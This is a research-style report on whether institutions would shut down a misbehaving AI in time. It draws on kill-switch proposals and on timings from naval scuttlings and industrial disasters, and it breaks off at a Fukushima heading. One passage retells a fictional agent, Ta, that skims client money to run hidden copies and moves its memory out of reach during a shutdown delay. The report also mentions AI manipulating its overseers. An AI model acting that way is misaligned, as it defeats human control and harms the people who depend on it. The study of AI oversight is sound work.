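# How quickly institutions destroy their own valuable assets in a crisis, and what this implies for shutting down dangerous AI

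## What is assumed when people say a dangerous AI would be switched off?

Many plans for using artificial intelligence (AI) safely include shutdown as a last resort. If a system begins to act against its operators' intentions, for instance by breaking into other computers or copying itself, the people in charge stop it and the damage ends there. Such a plan needs machinery that can stop the system, and it assumes that institutions will notice the danger, agree that it justifies the losses from a shutdown, and give the order while it can still help. Institutions have faced comparable choices before, so we can look for evidence of how long they take to act. Navies have sunk their own ships to keep them from an enemy, and companies have recalled products that were still selling well.

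### Who relies on the assumption

The idea of controlling intelligent machines by switching them off is nearly as old as the computer. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", the mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that think better than people do. He said that even if we could keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

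A decade later, the off switch had become a stock reply. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), complained of hearing "again and again" that learning machines bring no new danger because people can turn them off at will. "But can we?" he asked in the 1961 edition of his book *Cybernetics*, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Cybernetics Quotes*. He doubted that operators would have the information they needed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for *Science*, Wiener (1960) compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves work but who falls over because he cannot sense what position he is in. An operator may have a working switch and still not know "until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener also gave the example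 of a bottle factory that runs at full output until its owner, bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles, learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

The assumption entered politics in 2026. When asked in mid-September about AI going rogue, President Donald Trump replied that "we'll always have something to stop them" and called it "a little gear", according to Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026). Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published that month, quoted the remark and pointed out that no red button exists, because powerful systems run across many computers at once. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press text in JC Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026). A week later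 he added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to", as reported in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He did not explain in any of these remarks how anyone would know when to intervene.

People who fear AI much more than Trump does also count on being able to switch it off. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed his earlier statement in favour of a kill switch and called for a "robust off-switch". In July 2026 two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill to require one. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to guarantee that they can shut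 down their systems.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is mostly about the capability to shut models down. Large developers would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, "may" order a shutdown on determining that a serious incident has occurred, but is not required to. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could learn of it two weeks after the company did. The German broadcaster DW said in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) that even with the law in force, the scheme would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

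### The case that nobody would press the button

The fullest argument against the assumption that a dangerous AI would be switched off is *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* (2023), by the software engineer Steve Newman. He wrote it just after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Newman compares the dismissal to pushing a red emergency button, which worked until the board "unpushed" it under pressure.

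Newman argues that nobody in control wants to press such a button. Shutting down a commercial AI hurts shareholders, employees and customers, who know exactly what they are losing, while the benefit is a smaller chance of some unknown disaster, spread across everyone on Earth. At OpenAI, senior employees were about to receive multi-million-dollar payouts from a share sale that valued the company at a reported $86 billion, and Altman's departure would have ended the sale. Newman adds that the person at the button lives every day with the reasons for keeping the system running, whereas the reason for stopping it appears suddenly, is confusing, and is easy to discount.

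So people keep putting off the decision. Each delay is defensible by itself, because another forecast or engineering analysis is always on the way, and the choice finally falls to whoever is in charge at the worst moment. Newman's examples come from outside computing. In 2005 the mayor of New Orleans delayed a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people could not get out. In 2022 NASA managers left the Artemis I rocket on its launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have set them back weeks. By the time the forecast was unmistakable, they could no longer move it.

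Even a willing decision-maker may have no single switch to press. To stop GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, engineers would have had to shut down ChatGPT, several separate interfaces for programmers, and perhaps dozens of systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft also ran copies, and both companies probably had experimental versions that nobody had catalogued. A shutdown can also be reversed by accident, as happened on a small scale with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft took Tay offline in 2016, 16 hours after release, because Twitter users had taught it to produce offensive messages. A week later, staff accidentally put it back online during testing.

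Newman closes with a short story about an AI agent called Ta, which already has hundreds of millions of copies at work. Engineers notice that Ta requests more servers than it needs, but customers are happy and management does nothing. Someone then finds thousands of unexplained copies, paid for with money Ta skimmed from a client's profits. The company keeps this quiet while it works on a fix, and a second cluster turns up. The engineers recommend a shutdown, but the board wants clearer evidence before it cuts off thousands of business customers and asks for 24 hours of investigation. During that time, Ta starts moving its shared memory beyond the company's reach. When permission comes, an engineer switches off the main store of that memory but forgets the duplicate the company keeps for testing.

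These cases are suggestive evidence at best. Ta is invented, and Newman picked his real cases because they went badly. The real cases are also mixed. Artemis I survived the storm and flew to the Moon later the same month, so the managers' gamble succeeded. The Altman affair is the most awkward case, because the board did act, quickly and in secret. One reader replied under the essay that the board lost because it never gave a convincing reason. On that reading, people will accept a shutdown if those who order it can show why it is needed. Newman half agrees, since he also blames the board for not explaining itself. The remaining disagreement is about whether the people who first see a dangerous AI misbehave will have evidence that persuades everyone else, and how long they will take to get it.

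Newman proposes setting the criteria for a shutdown in advance, rehearsing the procedure, and giving the authority to shut an AI down to a truly independent body, like the range safety officer who blows up a failing rocket. Even so, he calls "we can always shut it down" an extremely questionable safety plan.

### Whether it works, and whether anyone orders it

The claim that a dangerous AI would be switched off assumes that the system would stop if someone gave the order, and that someone would give the order in time. People who argue about off switches often treat these as one question. The first assumption is technical, and engineers can work on it with tests and better hardware, though Axios reported that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. The second is about human decisions, and no laboratory test of the switch can settle it. The two are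 connected, because a capable system can spread, as Ta does, while people hesitate, but they need different evidence. What navies, farmers, manufacturers and governments have done is almost entirely evidence about the second, so the rest of this report focuses on it.

Measuring whether an institution acts "in time" requires dividing its response into three periods. Recognition time starts at the warning signal, the first evidence available to the institution that its asset is dangerous or about to be lost, and ends when someone able to act, or to ask for action, understands that signal. Decision time runs from recognition until someone gives a valid order to stop or destroy the asset. Execution time runs from the order until the last unit has stopped or been destroyed.

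Suppose a company runs a customer-service model in four data centres. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an automatic log records the model opening an account that nobody told it to open. An engineer reads the log at 3 p.m. on Wednesday and realises what it means, so recognition takes 54 hours. She asks for a shutdown. Her manager wants a second opinion, the lawyers want to see the customer contracts, and the chief executive signs the order at 11 a.m. on Friday, so the decision takes another 44 hours. Staff stop the model in all four data centres within minutes, but a partner firm has a test copy that runs until 5 p.m., so execution takes six hours. The whole process takes 104 hours, and a kill switch that stopped every copy instantly would have shortened it by six hours.

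The proportions are invented, but the arguments do concern different stages. Wiener worried about recognition. Newman writes mainly about decision, with some warnings about execution. The Kill Switch Act would help most with execution. Companies have also begun to work on the earlier stages. OpenAI, for example, now tells its responders to pause a suspicious agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

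Past crises are probably a better guide to how long people would take to decide to shut down a dangerous AI than to how long the shutdown would take. The people deciding are still managers, officials and boards with something to lose, but killing a herd takes days of physical work, while halting a program may take seconds.

### Pausing a model and deleting it

"Switching off" also covers two acts that involve very different losses. Suspension means stopping an asset in a way that can be undone, such as grounding an aircraft or pausing a model. Destruction is permanent, as when a herd is killed or every copy of a model is deleted. For AI, the difference depends on what happens to the model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has a copy can run the model again.

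By this standard the Kill Switch Act is a suspension law, despite its name. A company that receives a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. Investigators need the evidence, and a company should not lose its main product to a false alarm. A reversible order should also be easier to give, since the person giving it can undo a mistake the next day. The drawback is that the model can still be run while its weights exist, so other people can press for a reversal, as happened with Altman, or cause one through carelessness, as happened with Tay.

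Most of the dramatic older cases involve destruction, which is harder to order than a pause. A slow cull or scrapping is therefore better evidence of how long a company might take to delete a model than of how long it might take to pause one.

### Which cases are fair comparisons

An institution can destroy its own assets quickly for reasons that would not apply to an AI company. Four tests help identify these cases.

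An asset's residual value is what it would still be worth to its owner if it were not destroyed. A captain whose ship is about to fall into enemy hands gives up very little by sinking it, because his side has lost it either way. Military writers use the term "denial" for destroying an asset so that an enemy cannot use it. A frontier AI model, by contrast, has very high residual value. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company that deleted such a model would give up a working product and the revenue it brings in.

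It also matters who is in danger. Crews and plant operators who are at risk have a strong reason to hurry. When the danger falls on strangers, decision-makers face Newman's imbalance, in which stopping brings them immediate losses and the benefits go to other people. A rogue AI could in principle harm everyone, including its makers, but the early damage would more likely fall on outsiders whose computers or money it had used.

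It also matters whether the institution could undo the act. We can learn more about pausing a model from cases where aircraft were grounded or sales were halted, and more about deleting one from cases where animals were slaughtered or ships were scuttled.

The last test is whether the danger was certain, because certainty removes any good reason to wait. When a warning is ambiguous, some delay is sensible, and outsiders will struggle to distinguish it from reluctance to write off sunk costs, meaning unrecoverable money or effort. Warnings about AI systems are likely to be ambiguous for some time. A warning might be an odd log entry, or a pattern that could be a bug.

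A navy that sinks a doomed warship within minutes is acting quickly under nearly the easiest conditions. The useful comparisons are cases where the asset still had value, the threat was mostly to other people, and reasonable colleagues could dispute the evidence. No past case matches in every respect, because none of the ships or herds could hide a copy of itself or argue with its owner about whether it should survive. One of Newman's worries is that an AI might manipulate the people who could shut it down.

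### The cases nobody wrote down

Even well-chosen comparisons come from a distorted record. Historians write about fleets scuttled on their commanders' orders, and official inquiries examine the disasters that followed when someone failed to act. When a supervisor sees a strange reading, stops the line, finds a fault and restarts a few hours later, the only record is an entry in a maintenance log.

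A timely shutdown prevents the disaster that would have been the best evidence it was needed. Newman touches on this when he discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in January 1986 despite explicit warnings. The shuttle broke apart, killing everyone aboard. Newman notes that if managers had delayed the launch, there would have been no explosion to prove them right. The person who orders a timely shutdown may even look foolish, which is one more reason not to order it, and the case is forgotten as a minor delay.

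The recorded cases are biased in more than one direction. Inquiry reports make institutions look slower than they are, because they start from failures, while celebrated cases of institutions destroying their own assets make them look more resolute. Ignored warnings that came to nothing are also missing, so it is hard to judge how often waiting was right.

The average time between warning and destruction can also mislead, because it can include only cases in which destruction eventually happened. Challenger has no decision time, because nobody gave the order to stop. Leaving out such cases makes the average too short, especially in the fields where institutions are worst at acting. Complete registers are the best protection where they exist, such as a list of every infected farm in an epidemic or every recall in an industry over several years, because they include the ordinary cases as well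 as the famous ones. No such register exists for scuttled ships and abandoned weapons, so times are available only for the cases somebody thought worth recording.

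## How fast have navies sunk their own ships?

Scuttling a ship means its own crew deliberately sinks it, usually by opening valves below the waterline. Crews have scuttled whole fleets within hours, which is about the best evidence that an institution can destroy something huge and expensive at short notice. Witnesses noted the times during the two largest cases, at Scapa Flow in 1919 and Toulon in 1942, so we know fairly precisely how long each stage took.

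### Scapa Flow, 1919

After the armistice of November 1918, Germany sent most of its modern surface fleet, eventually 74 ships, to Scapa Flow, a British anchorage in the Orkney Islands. The ships remained German, with German crews under Rear Admiral Ludwig von Reuter, while the victors negotiated over them in Paris. France and Italy each wanted a quarter of the fleet, and Britain wanted to destroy it. The armistice forbade the Germans from destroying the ships.

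Reuter mentioned scuttling to his chief of staff as early as January. He started detailed planning in May, when he learned what the peace terms might be. On 9 May the head of the German Admiralty, Adolf von Trotha, wrote to him that surrendering the ships was "out of the question". Salvage crews later found the letter aboard the light cruiser Emden. The U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence's *The Sinking of the German Ships at Scapa Flow* (1919), a translation of the British admirals' reports, includes the letter and Reuter's own orders.

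The British commander-in-chief, Admiral Charles Madden, concluded that Reuter was following instructions from Germany. *Scapa Lies*, a newspaper article of March 1920, accused Berlin of lying about its part but admitted that Trotha gave no direct order to scuttle. *The fleet, the prestige object of the German Empire at the bottom* (Reitz, 2024) says that Reuter acted on his own initiative. Trotha's letter reads more like encouragement than an order, and Reuter's instructions to his captains allowed for surrender, which is hard to reconcile with a command to sink the fleet whatever happened.

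Those instructions, dated 17 June, went round the fleet on the 18th, just after about 2,200 men had left for home. Each captain was to prepare his ship to sink as fast as possible once the signal came. Doors and hatches had to be fixed open so that nobody could close them again. Captains decided which sailors to tell, and officers watched for the signal themselves, day and night, because Reuter did not fully trust the men. Captains were to treat a British demand for surrender as an attack and sink their ships. One captain recorded that the valves were greased to turn at a touch, with large hammers beside them. In paragraph eleven, Reuter wrote that he meant to sink the ships only if the enemy tried to take them without the German government's consent. If the government agreed to give them up, he would hand them over, to the "everlasting shame" of those responsible.

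Reuter gave the signal because he mistakenly thought the armistice had expired. He concluded this on the morning of Saturday 21 June, when he read in an English newspaper that the Allies had rejected Germany's counter-proposals. That Saturday had been the Allies' deadline for Germany to accept the peace terms, but they had extended it to Monday evening, and nobody officially told Reuter. Madden knew of the extension but failed to tell Vice Admiral Sydney Fremantle, who commanded the squadron guarding the Germans and learned of it from the press.

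Fremantle's squadron had just left harbour for torpedo practice. According to Orkney Museums' *The Scuttling of the German Fleet*, Reuter suspected that it would return at speed and seize his ships, although he told a British interpreter that he would have sunk them whether or not Fremantle was in port. At about 10:00 he told his captains to stand by, and at 11:20 he hoisted the signal to scuttle, "Paragraph eleven".

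Reuter was right that Fremantle planned to seize the fleet, but he was wrong about when. Fremantle had postponed the seizure from that Saturday night to the Monday, the day Germany accepted the peace terms. If Reuter had known the real deadline and waited for it, paragraph eleven of his own orders would have required him to give up the ships.

Lieutenant Steiner, the officer in charge of the destroyers, told the British that his crews had been ready for a month and carried out the order five minutes after receiving it. The British noticed nothing for about forty minutes. Around noon the battleship Friedrich der Grosse began to list heavily, and she sank at 12:10, fifty minutes after the signal. Strauss, an American admiral, drove to the shore to watch and counted only three German battleships still afloat at 15:30 (*Sinking of the Interned German Fleet at Scapa Flow*, 1919).

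The British reports time the last two big sinkings at 16:15 (Hindenburg) and 16:30 (Markgraf), but the usual account has Hindenburg sinking at 17:00. Strauss watched one large ship settle upright and then, soon after 16:20, another roll over when her tow line broke, which fits the earlier times better. The scuttling therefore took between 5 hours 10 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and 52 of the 74 ships sank. Vaisset and Vial (2020), in *Succès ou échec ?*, put the loss at about 400,000 tonnes and call it the largest scuttling in history. British crews saved most of the other 22 ships by running them aground, in some cases after driving German sailors back on board with rifle fire.

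The decision took much longer than the sinking. Reuter had been thinking about it since January, and six weeks passed between Trotha's letter and the signal to sink the ships. The last step, from reading the newspaper to raising the signal flags, took only hours.

### Toulon, 1942

In November 1942 the best of the remaining French navy lay at Toulon, on the Mediterranean coast. It belonged to the Vichy government, which had collaborated with Germany since the French defeat of 1940. Lecoq (2022), in *Toulon, 27 novembre 1942. Le sabordage de la Flotte*, dates the instructions for scuttling the fleet to December 1940 and says that commanders had repeated them many times since.

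On 8 November Allied troops landed in French North Africa, and on the 11th German troops marched into the unoccupied part of France. That day the navy minister, Admiral Gabriel Auphan, ordered the two admirals at Toulon to keep foreign troops out of the navy's bases and ships without bloodshed, and to settle matters by local negotiation. If that proved impossible, they were to scuttle the ships. The admirals therefore had valid conditional orders to scuttle 16 days before they needed them.

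The Germans entered Toulon at about 4:00 on 27 November. They captured Vice Admiral André Marquis, who commanded the port, in his headquarters, but did not stop his chief of staff from telephoning the arsenal. The warning soon reached Admiral Jean de Laborde, commander of the seagoing fleet, on his flagship Strasbourg. Laborde, taken aback, told his crews to prepare for scuttling and to fire on intruders, but did not yet order them to scuttle. At 5:25, as German tanks rolled through the main gate, Strasbourg sent the order to scuttle by radio, visual signals and dispatch boat. Fighting broke out around the flagship at 6:45, and when a German officer demanded that Laborde hand over the ship, he replied that it had already sunk.

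By this account, recognition took a few minutes, the final decision took about 85 minutes, and sinking the flagship took roughly 80 more. Lecoq's times are later, with the Germans arriving at 4:30 and the order going out at around 6:00, but the interval between them is about the same.

French crews destroyed 77 vessels by the usual count. Lecoq counts nearly ninety, and Vaisset and Vial count more than a hundred, probably because historians disagree about how many tugs and harbour craft to include. The Germans captured three disarmed destroyers, four badly damaged submarines and 39 small ships, most of which the French had already sabotaged.

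Some of this was luck. The main German column got lost in the arsenal and ran an hour late, and French sentries then held it up at the gate by pretending to need paperwork. If the tanks had been on schedule, they would have arrived about an hour before Laborde gave his order. Canuel writes in *An Ambiguous Partnership* that the admirals had advance warning of the German attack. That is hard to reconcile with Lecoq's account of the night before, when the fleet's boilers were cold, shore leave had resumed and officers could sleep at home.

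There were also signs of reluctance. The engineers' original orders were to capsize the ships, which would have made them very hard to raise. The navy changed the orders to sinking them on an even keel so that it could recover them after the war. The captain of the Dunkerque, a battleship already crippled and in dry dock, refused to scuttle her until his colleague on the neighbouring cruiser persuaded him.

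Reluctance to sail away was a more serious problem. In the first days after 11 November the fleet could probably have escaped. Lecoq cites a German naval estimate that the fleet needed four to six hours to get under way, and historians have found that Hitler knew he had no means of stopping it. The crews had falsified their fuel reports and secretly stored enough fuel to reach North Africa. Men on the cruiser Colbert shouted for the ship to put to sea. Admiral François Darlan, the navy's former chief, who had changed sides in Algiers, called on the fleet to join him. Laborde refused to move without a formal order from the government. He asked his captains to promise not to act against Germany and its allies, and all but one agreed.

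The ships were valuable during those two weeks, at least to anyone prepared to sail them. By 5:25 on the 27th the admirals had let every other option lapse, and they could only scuttle the ships or lose them to the Germans. Even then, five submarines escaped from the harbour, and three of them reached Algeria. After the war a French court sentenced Laborde to death, partly for failing to save the fleet. He went to prison instead and was pardoned in 1951.

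### Novorossiysk: an order that the crews put to a vote

A quarter of a century earlier, Russia's new Soviet government had also tried to have its fleet destroyed from a distance. The best ships of its Black Sea Fleet had moved east from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk to escape the German army. On 24 May 1918 Vladimir Lenin, the head of the government, wrote a one-sentence instruction that, given the "hopelessness of the situation", the fleet "must be destroyed forthwith" (Lenin, 1938). The first of these ships sank 25 days later.

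The government was partly to blame, because it gave two conflicting orders at once. Germany demanded that the ships return to Sevastopol under the Brest-Litovsk peace treaty and threatened to occupy central Russia if they did not. The American consul in Moscow reported in *The Consul at Moscow (Poole) to the Secretary of State* that the Soviet authorities had therefore ordered the fleet to sail. They also secretly told its acting commander, Alexander Tikhmenev, to sink it. Lenin sent Fyodor Raskolnikov, a senior Bolshevik naval official, south to arrange the scuttling, according to the Marxists Internet Archive introduction to his memoirs. Raskolnikov recalled in *The Fate of the Black Sea Fleet* that Lenin telephoned him in early June and told him to come at once.

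Meanwhile Tikhmenev held a referendum. *Sinking of ships of the Black Sea Fleet in Tsemes Bay* gives 900 votes for surrender at Sevastopol and 450 for scuttling, with other sailors choosing to wait or fight. Tikhmenev dismissed the sailors who wanted to wait or fight as evaders and declared that Sevastopol had won. A minority of officers, led by the commander of the destroyer Kerch, added those sailors' votes to the votes for scuttling and found a majority against surrender.

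Each side did what it had voted for. The battleship Volya and several smaller warships returned to Sevastopol and came under German control. The Kerch torpedoed the other big battleship, Svobodnaya Rossiya ("Free Russia"), at Novorossiysk, according to a German statement in the Taihape Daily Times' *German Black Sea Fleet* (1918). Poole counted about eight smaller vessels that their crews blew up. On 1 July a British minister told Parliament that a large part of the fleet had fallen into German hands (Hansard, 1918).

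At Novorossiysk, an order from the top was not enough to get the ships sunk quickly. The crews had not agreed in advance to sink them, they had a second official order that contradicted the first, and they could see an alternative in which the ships survived. We cannot tell from this one case which of these mattered most.

### Why the sinking itself went so fast

Ships are easy to sink by opening a valve, which must be part of why navies have destroyed them so quickly. But ease cannot be the whole explanation, because a parked aircraft is much easier to wreck than a battleship, and the Vichy air force handed over most of its aircraft intact. Hitler was dissolving the Vichy army and air force in the same weeks of November 1942, and they had no more hope of keeping their equipment than the navy had. With rare exceptions, both surrendered it undamaged. Vaisset and Vial count 1,271 captured combat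 aircraft, of which more than 700 flew again for Germany and Italy, as well as at least 800 artillery pieces and 6,000 mortars.

So the prospect of losing an asset to the enemy is not enough to make an institution destroy it. According to Vaisset and Vial, all navies share a code of honour under which a captain must destroy his ship rather than let it fall into foreign hands. This code is one likely reason the navy behaved differently from the army and air force, though Vaisset and Vial do not offer that explanation themselves. It would also help to explain why navies prepare, since officers who regard scuttling as a duty write instructions for it and think about which valves to open.

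Individual ships show the effect of the preparation. At Toulon, German troops boarded the cruiser Jean de Vienne and disarmed her demolition charges, but her crew had already opened the valves and she flooded. On the Dupleix, the Germans closed the valves, but the captain had the charges lit with shortened fuses. Either method alone would have failed on one of the two ships. The Office of Naval Intelligence translation includes Madden's estimate that a large battleship at Scapa Flow could sink within 25 minutes to an hour of the order, too fast for even a nearby squadron to save her. Reuter's flagship, the Emden, was the exception. Fremantle reported a panic on board and a much less efficient attempt at sinking, possibly because three British trawlers lay alongside, and his men beached her.

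Preparation also made scuttling hard to call off. On 30 April 1945, Admiral Karl Dönitz launched Operation Regenbogen, the destruction of Germany's submarines before the Allies could take them. Four days later, German forces in the north-west surrendered on terms that required them to hand over their ships intact, and Dönitz cancelled the operation. Many captains were ready to sink their boats and believed they ought to, so they did it anyway. Vaisset and Vial put the total at more than 200, including some that crews scuttled on local initiative. Anyone who wants a fast and well-rehearsed way to destroy something should probably worry that people will go ahead after the order is cancelled, as well as that they will hesitate.

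When German troops moved to seize the Danish navy at Copenhagen on 29 August 1943, its crews scuttled 32 of about 50 vessels. Six others escaped, and the Germans took 14 intact. The success rate was similar to Reuter's, but the fleet was much smaller.

### Ships that their owners could still use

In all of these cases, the navy expected to lose the ship whatever it did. It sank the ship to keep the enemy from using it, and lost little by doing so, because a captured ship has no value to the navy that lost it and may soon be used against that navy. To see how much this matters, we need cases in which the navy could still have kept the ship.

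When Italy changed sides in September 1943, its navy faced a German takeover much as the French had. Most of the fleet at La Spezia sailed for Allied ports. German bombers sank the battleship Roma on the way, killing 1,552 people according to Lecoq. The navy scuttled only the ships that could not sail. The French had done the same in their Atlantic ports in June 1940, when they wrecked about 170,000 tonnes of shipping that could not get away, much of it under repair or construction.

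The most instructive case is a French admiral's refusal to scuttle his ships. In July 1940, just after France signed an armistice with Germany, Britain feared that Germany would take the French fleet. On 3 July a British force arrived off Mers-el-Kébir, a naval base in French Algeria, and gave Admiral Marcel Gensoul an ultimatum. He could join the British, take his ships to a British or Caribbean port under restrictions, or sink them within six hours. Gensoul accepted none of these. After a day of failed negotiations the British opened fire, destroying or badly damaging most of the ships in port and killing more than a thousand French sailors.

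To Gensoul, the ships were not lost. No German forces were nearby, and the armistice left the ships under French control, at least on paper. The fleet was also one of the French government's few remaining sources of bargaining power. The danger lay in the future and fell mainly on Britain, and reasonable people could dispute it. Darlan had promised Churchill that he would never hand the fleet over, and the scuttling at Toulon later suggested that the promise had some value. Mers-el-Kébir is a closer match for a dangerous AI than Scapa Flow is, because outsiders asked an owner to destroy a working asset that might later harm them, and he refused.

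Gensoul had reasons to refuse besides the fleet's residual value. He was facing the guns of a country that had been his ally two weeks earlier, and few officers would sink their ships on a foreigner's orders. National pride and mistrust might have led him to refuse even if the fleet had been worthless. Still, the contrast with Toulon is striking because it involves the same navy and, in one instance, the same ship. The captain of the Dunkerque, a battleship the British had crippled at Mers-el-Kébir, needed persuading to scuttle it at Toulon in 1942.

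The British had more success when they asked for less. That same week, a French squadron in Alexandria agreed to disarm and stay in harbour with skeleton crews, as Canuel describes. The squadron had little choice, since the British controlled the port. But disarmament was reversible and killed no one, and more than two years later the ships, some 65,000 tonnes in all, were still there.

| Case | Warning to order | Order to last sinking | Outcome |
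|---|---|---|---|
| Novorossiysk, 1918 | Unclear | 25 days, for the ships that sank | Fleet divided between scuttling and surrender |
| Scapa Flow, 1919 | About six weeks from Trotha's letter | 5 h 10 min to 5 h 40 min | 52 of 74 ships sunk |
| Mers-el-Kébir, 1940 | No order, with six hours on offer | None | British attack |
| Toulon, 1942 | About 85 minutes from the German entry | About 80 minutes for the flagship, a few hours in all | 77 vessels destroyed |
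| Copenhagen, 1943 | Within a day | Within a day | 32 of about 50 vessels sunk |
| German submarines, 1945 | Unclear | Mostly within a week | More than 200 sunk, many against orders |

### What is left of the comparison with AI

A company with a misbehaving AI model would rarely be in the position of a captain who sees enemy tanks on the quay. The closest equivalent to keeping a ship from the enemy would be deleting a model after a thief copied its weights, but that would be a poor response because the thief would keep his copy and the company would lose its own. More likely, the model would still be serving customers and bringing in money while a few engineers worried about something in the logs. Laborde was in a similar position on 12 November, when he could still have used his fleet, and he did very little for the next two weeks.

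A false alarm would also do a company much more harm. Reuter sank his ships because he had misread a newspaper, but this hardly mattered to Germany, which was about to lose them under the peace treaty. A company that deleted a model on equally bad information would lose a product worth perhaps billions. It should ask for better evidence than Reuter had, which takes time to gather, so even a sensible, unbiased company should be slower than a navy.

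The decision may also depend on how colleagues would treat the person who gave the order. After Scapa Flow, Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who had commanded the German fleet in the war, rejoiced that the sinking had wiped away the "stain of surrender". Reuter became a hero at home. The French were less sure about Toulon. They first paid tribute to a heroic sacrifice but later put the admirals on trial, and the navy eventually chose to honour the submarines that had escaped. But on the day, French officers could believe that they were doing their duty. AI companies have no comparable tradition of regarding the deletion of their best model as honourable, and Newman's account of the Altman affair suggests that managers' colleagues might consider it dishonourable.

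The naval practice that an AI company could most easily copy is preparation. It could work out in advance where every copy of a model runs and rehearse stopping it, as Reuter's captains rehearsed in their heads which valves to open. But this would mainly shorten execution, which is likely to be the quickest stage for software anyway. Auphan's standing order of 11 November went further by also settling the decision in advance. Laborde only had to recognise that its condition had been met. He was warned by telephone soon after 4:00, but still held back until the tanks were coming through the gate. An AI company could write down conditions too, such as a model deceiving its operators, but these would be much harder to recognise than the arrival of tanks.

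## How fast do operators sacrifice a plant or a trading system that is failing?

The operators of an oil platform or a trading system resemble an AI company more than a navy scuttling its ships does, because the thing they have to stop is still earning money when it starts to do harm. The navy has usually lost its ships already. The fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 and the runaway trading at Knight Capital in 2012 are all documented well enough to time. The timings give less support than one might expect to critics' accusations that the operators in the first two cases put production or property before safety.

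### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept pumping

On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump tripped on Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental Petroleum ran in the North Sea. The operators apparently started the standby pump without knowing that it was missing a safety valve, because the paperwork for the valve was in a different office. Liquid gas leaked out and exploded at about 22:00, and the fire that followed killed 167 men. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018), which retells the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry, puts the financial losses at about £2 billion.

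Production on Piper itself stopped at once. The control room operator, Geoff Bollands, pressed the emergency stop after the blast and then escaped. But two other platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, sent their oil into the same pipeline to a terminal in Orkney. A valve on Piper's end of that line seems not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other platforms flowed back onto Piper. It fed a pool fire beneath the gas pipes, and at 22:20 the pipe that carried gas from Tartan burst. Macleod and Richardson write that Piper was doomed after that.

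Tartan began to shut down its oil production about 40 minutes after the first explosion on Piper, at about 22:40, and Claymore after about an hour, at about 23:00. The managers of both platforms knew by shortly before 22:20 that Piper had exploded and was on fire, but they decided to carry on until they heard from Aberdeen. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, their crews could see the flames but did not feel empowered to stop without an instruction from shore. A teaching handout from Road Safety Education Victoria attributes the delay to company pressure to maintain production. A manager may lack permission to stop, or may have it and be afraid to use it, but the resulting behaviour is the same. Cullen wrote that a platform manager's decisions can mean life or death and that the post demands an ability to command. Larken (1995), who had supervised the training of submarine commanders,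 thought nobody had expressed this better.

Piper's earnings give a rough upper limit on what shutting down Claymore would have cost. At its peak in 1979, Piper was the most productive platform in the world, and its oil was worth $5 million a day, according to a speaker at a National Academies workshop. If Claymore had earned as much, an hour's stop would have cost about $210,000, and most of that oil would have stayed in the ground to be sold later. Restarting a platform can take much longer than an hour, but even a week without production would have cost $35 million, roughly a hundredth of what the disaster cost. A manager who thought there was a one in fifty chance that his oil was feeding the fire should have stopped production on financial grounds alone.

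The managers may have put the chance lower than that. Someone on Claymore could reasonably have assumed that Piper's own emergency stop had cut the platform off from the pipeline. They could not see a leaking valve some 20 miles away, and nobody on Piper could tell them about it because its radio room was out of action within minutes.

The lost communications probably mattered more than the managers' hesitation. Macleod and Richardson think shutting the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. But if the platform was beyond saving from 22:20, the managers had only a few minutes after learning of the fire in which a shutdown could have saved it. A nearby ship had broadcast a mayday at 22:01, and the best chance to save the platform came in the next quarter of an hour, before either manager knew what had happened. The later delay could still have led to more deaths by making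 the fire worse, since men were trapped on board for more than an hour afterwards.

The gas was a harder problem. Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers, attributes the severity of the accident largely to oil and gas from the ruptured pipelines. The three gas lines held close to 2,000 tonnes at high pressure, and a report that Occidental commissioned in 1986 had warned that they would take hours to depressurise. Macleod and Richardson conclude that venting the gas from the other platforms faster would almost certainly not have averted the disaster, because too little could have escaped in the time available. Nobody on any platform could have stopped the gas-fed part of the fire, however decisive they were.

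Bollands was in the damaged control room and acted within moments, while the two managers were miles away and waited for a phone call. This fits the pattern suggested earlier, that people stop faster when they are in danger themselves.

### Fukushima Daiichi and the cost of seawater

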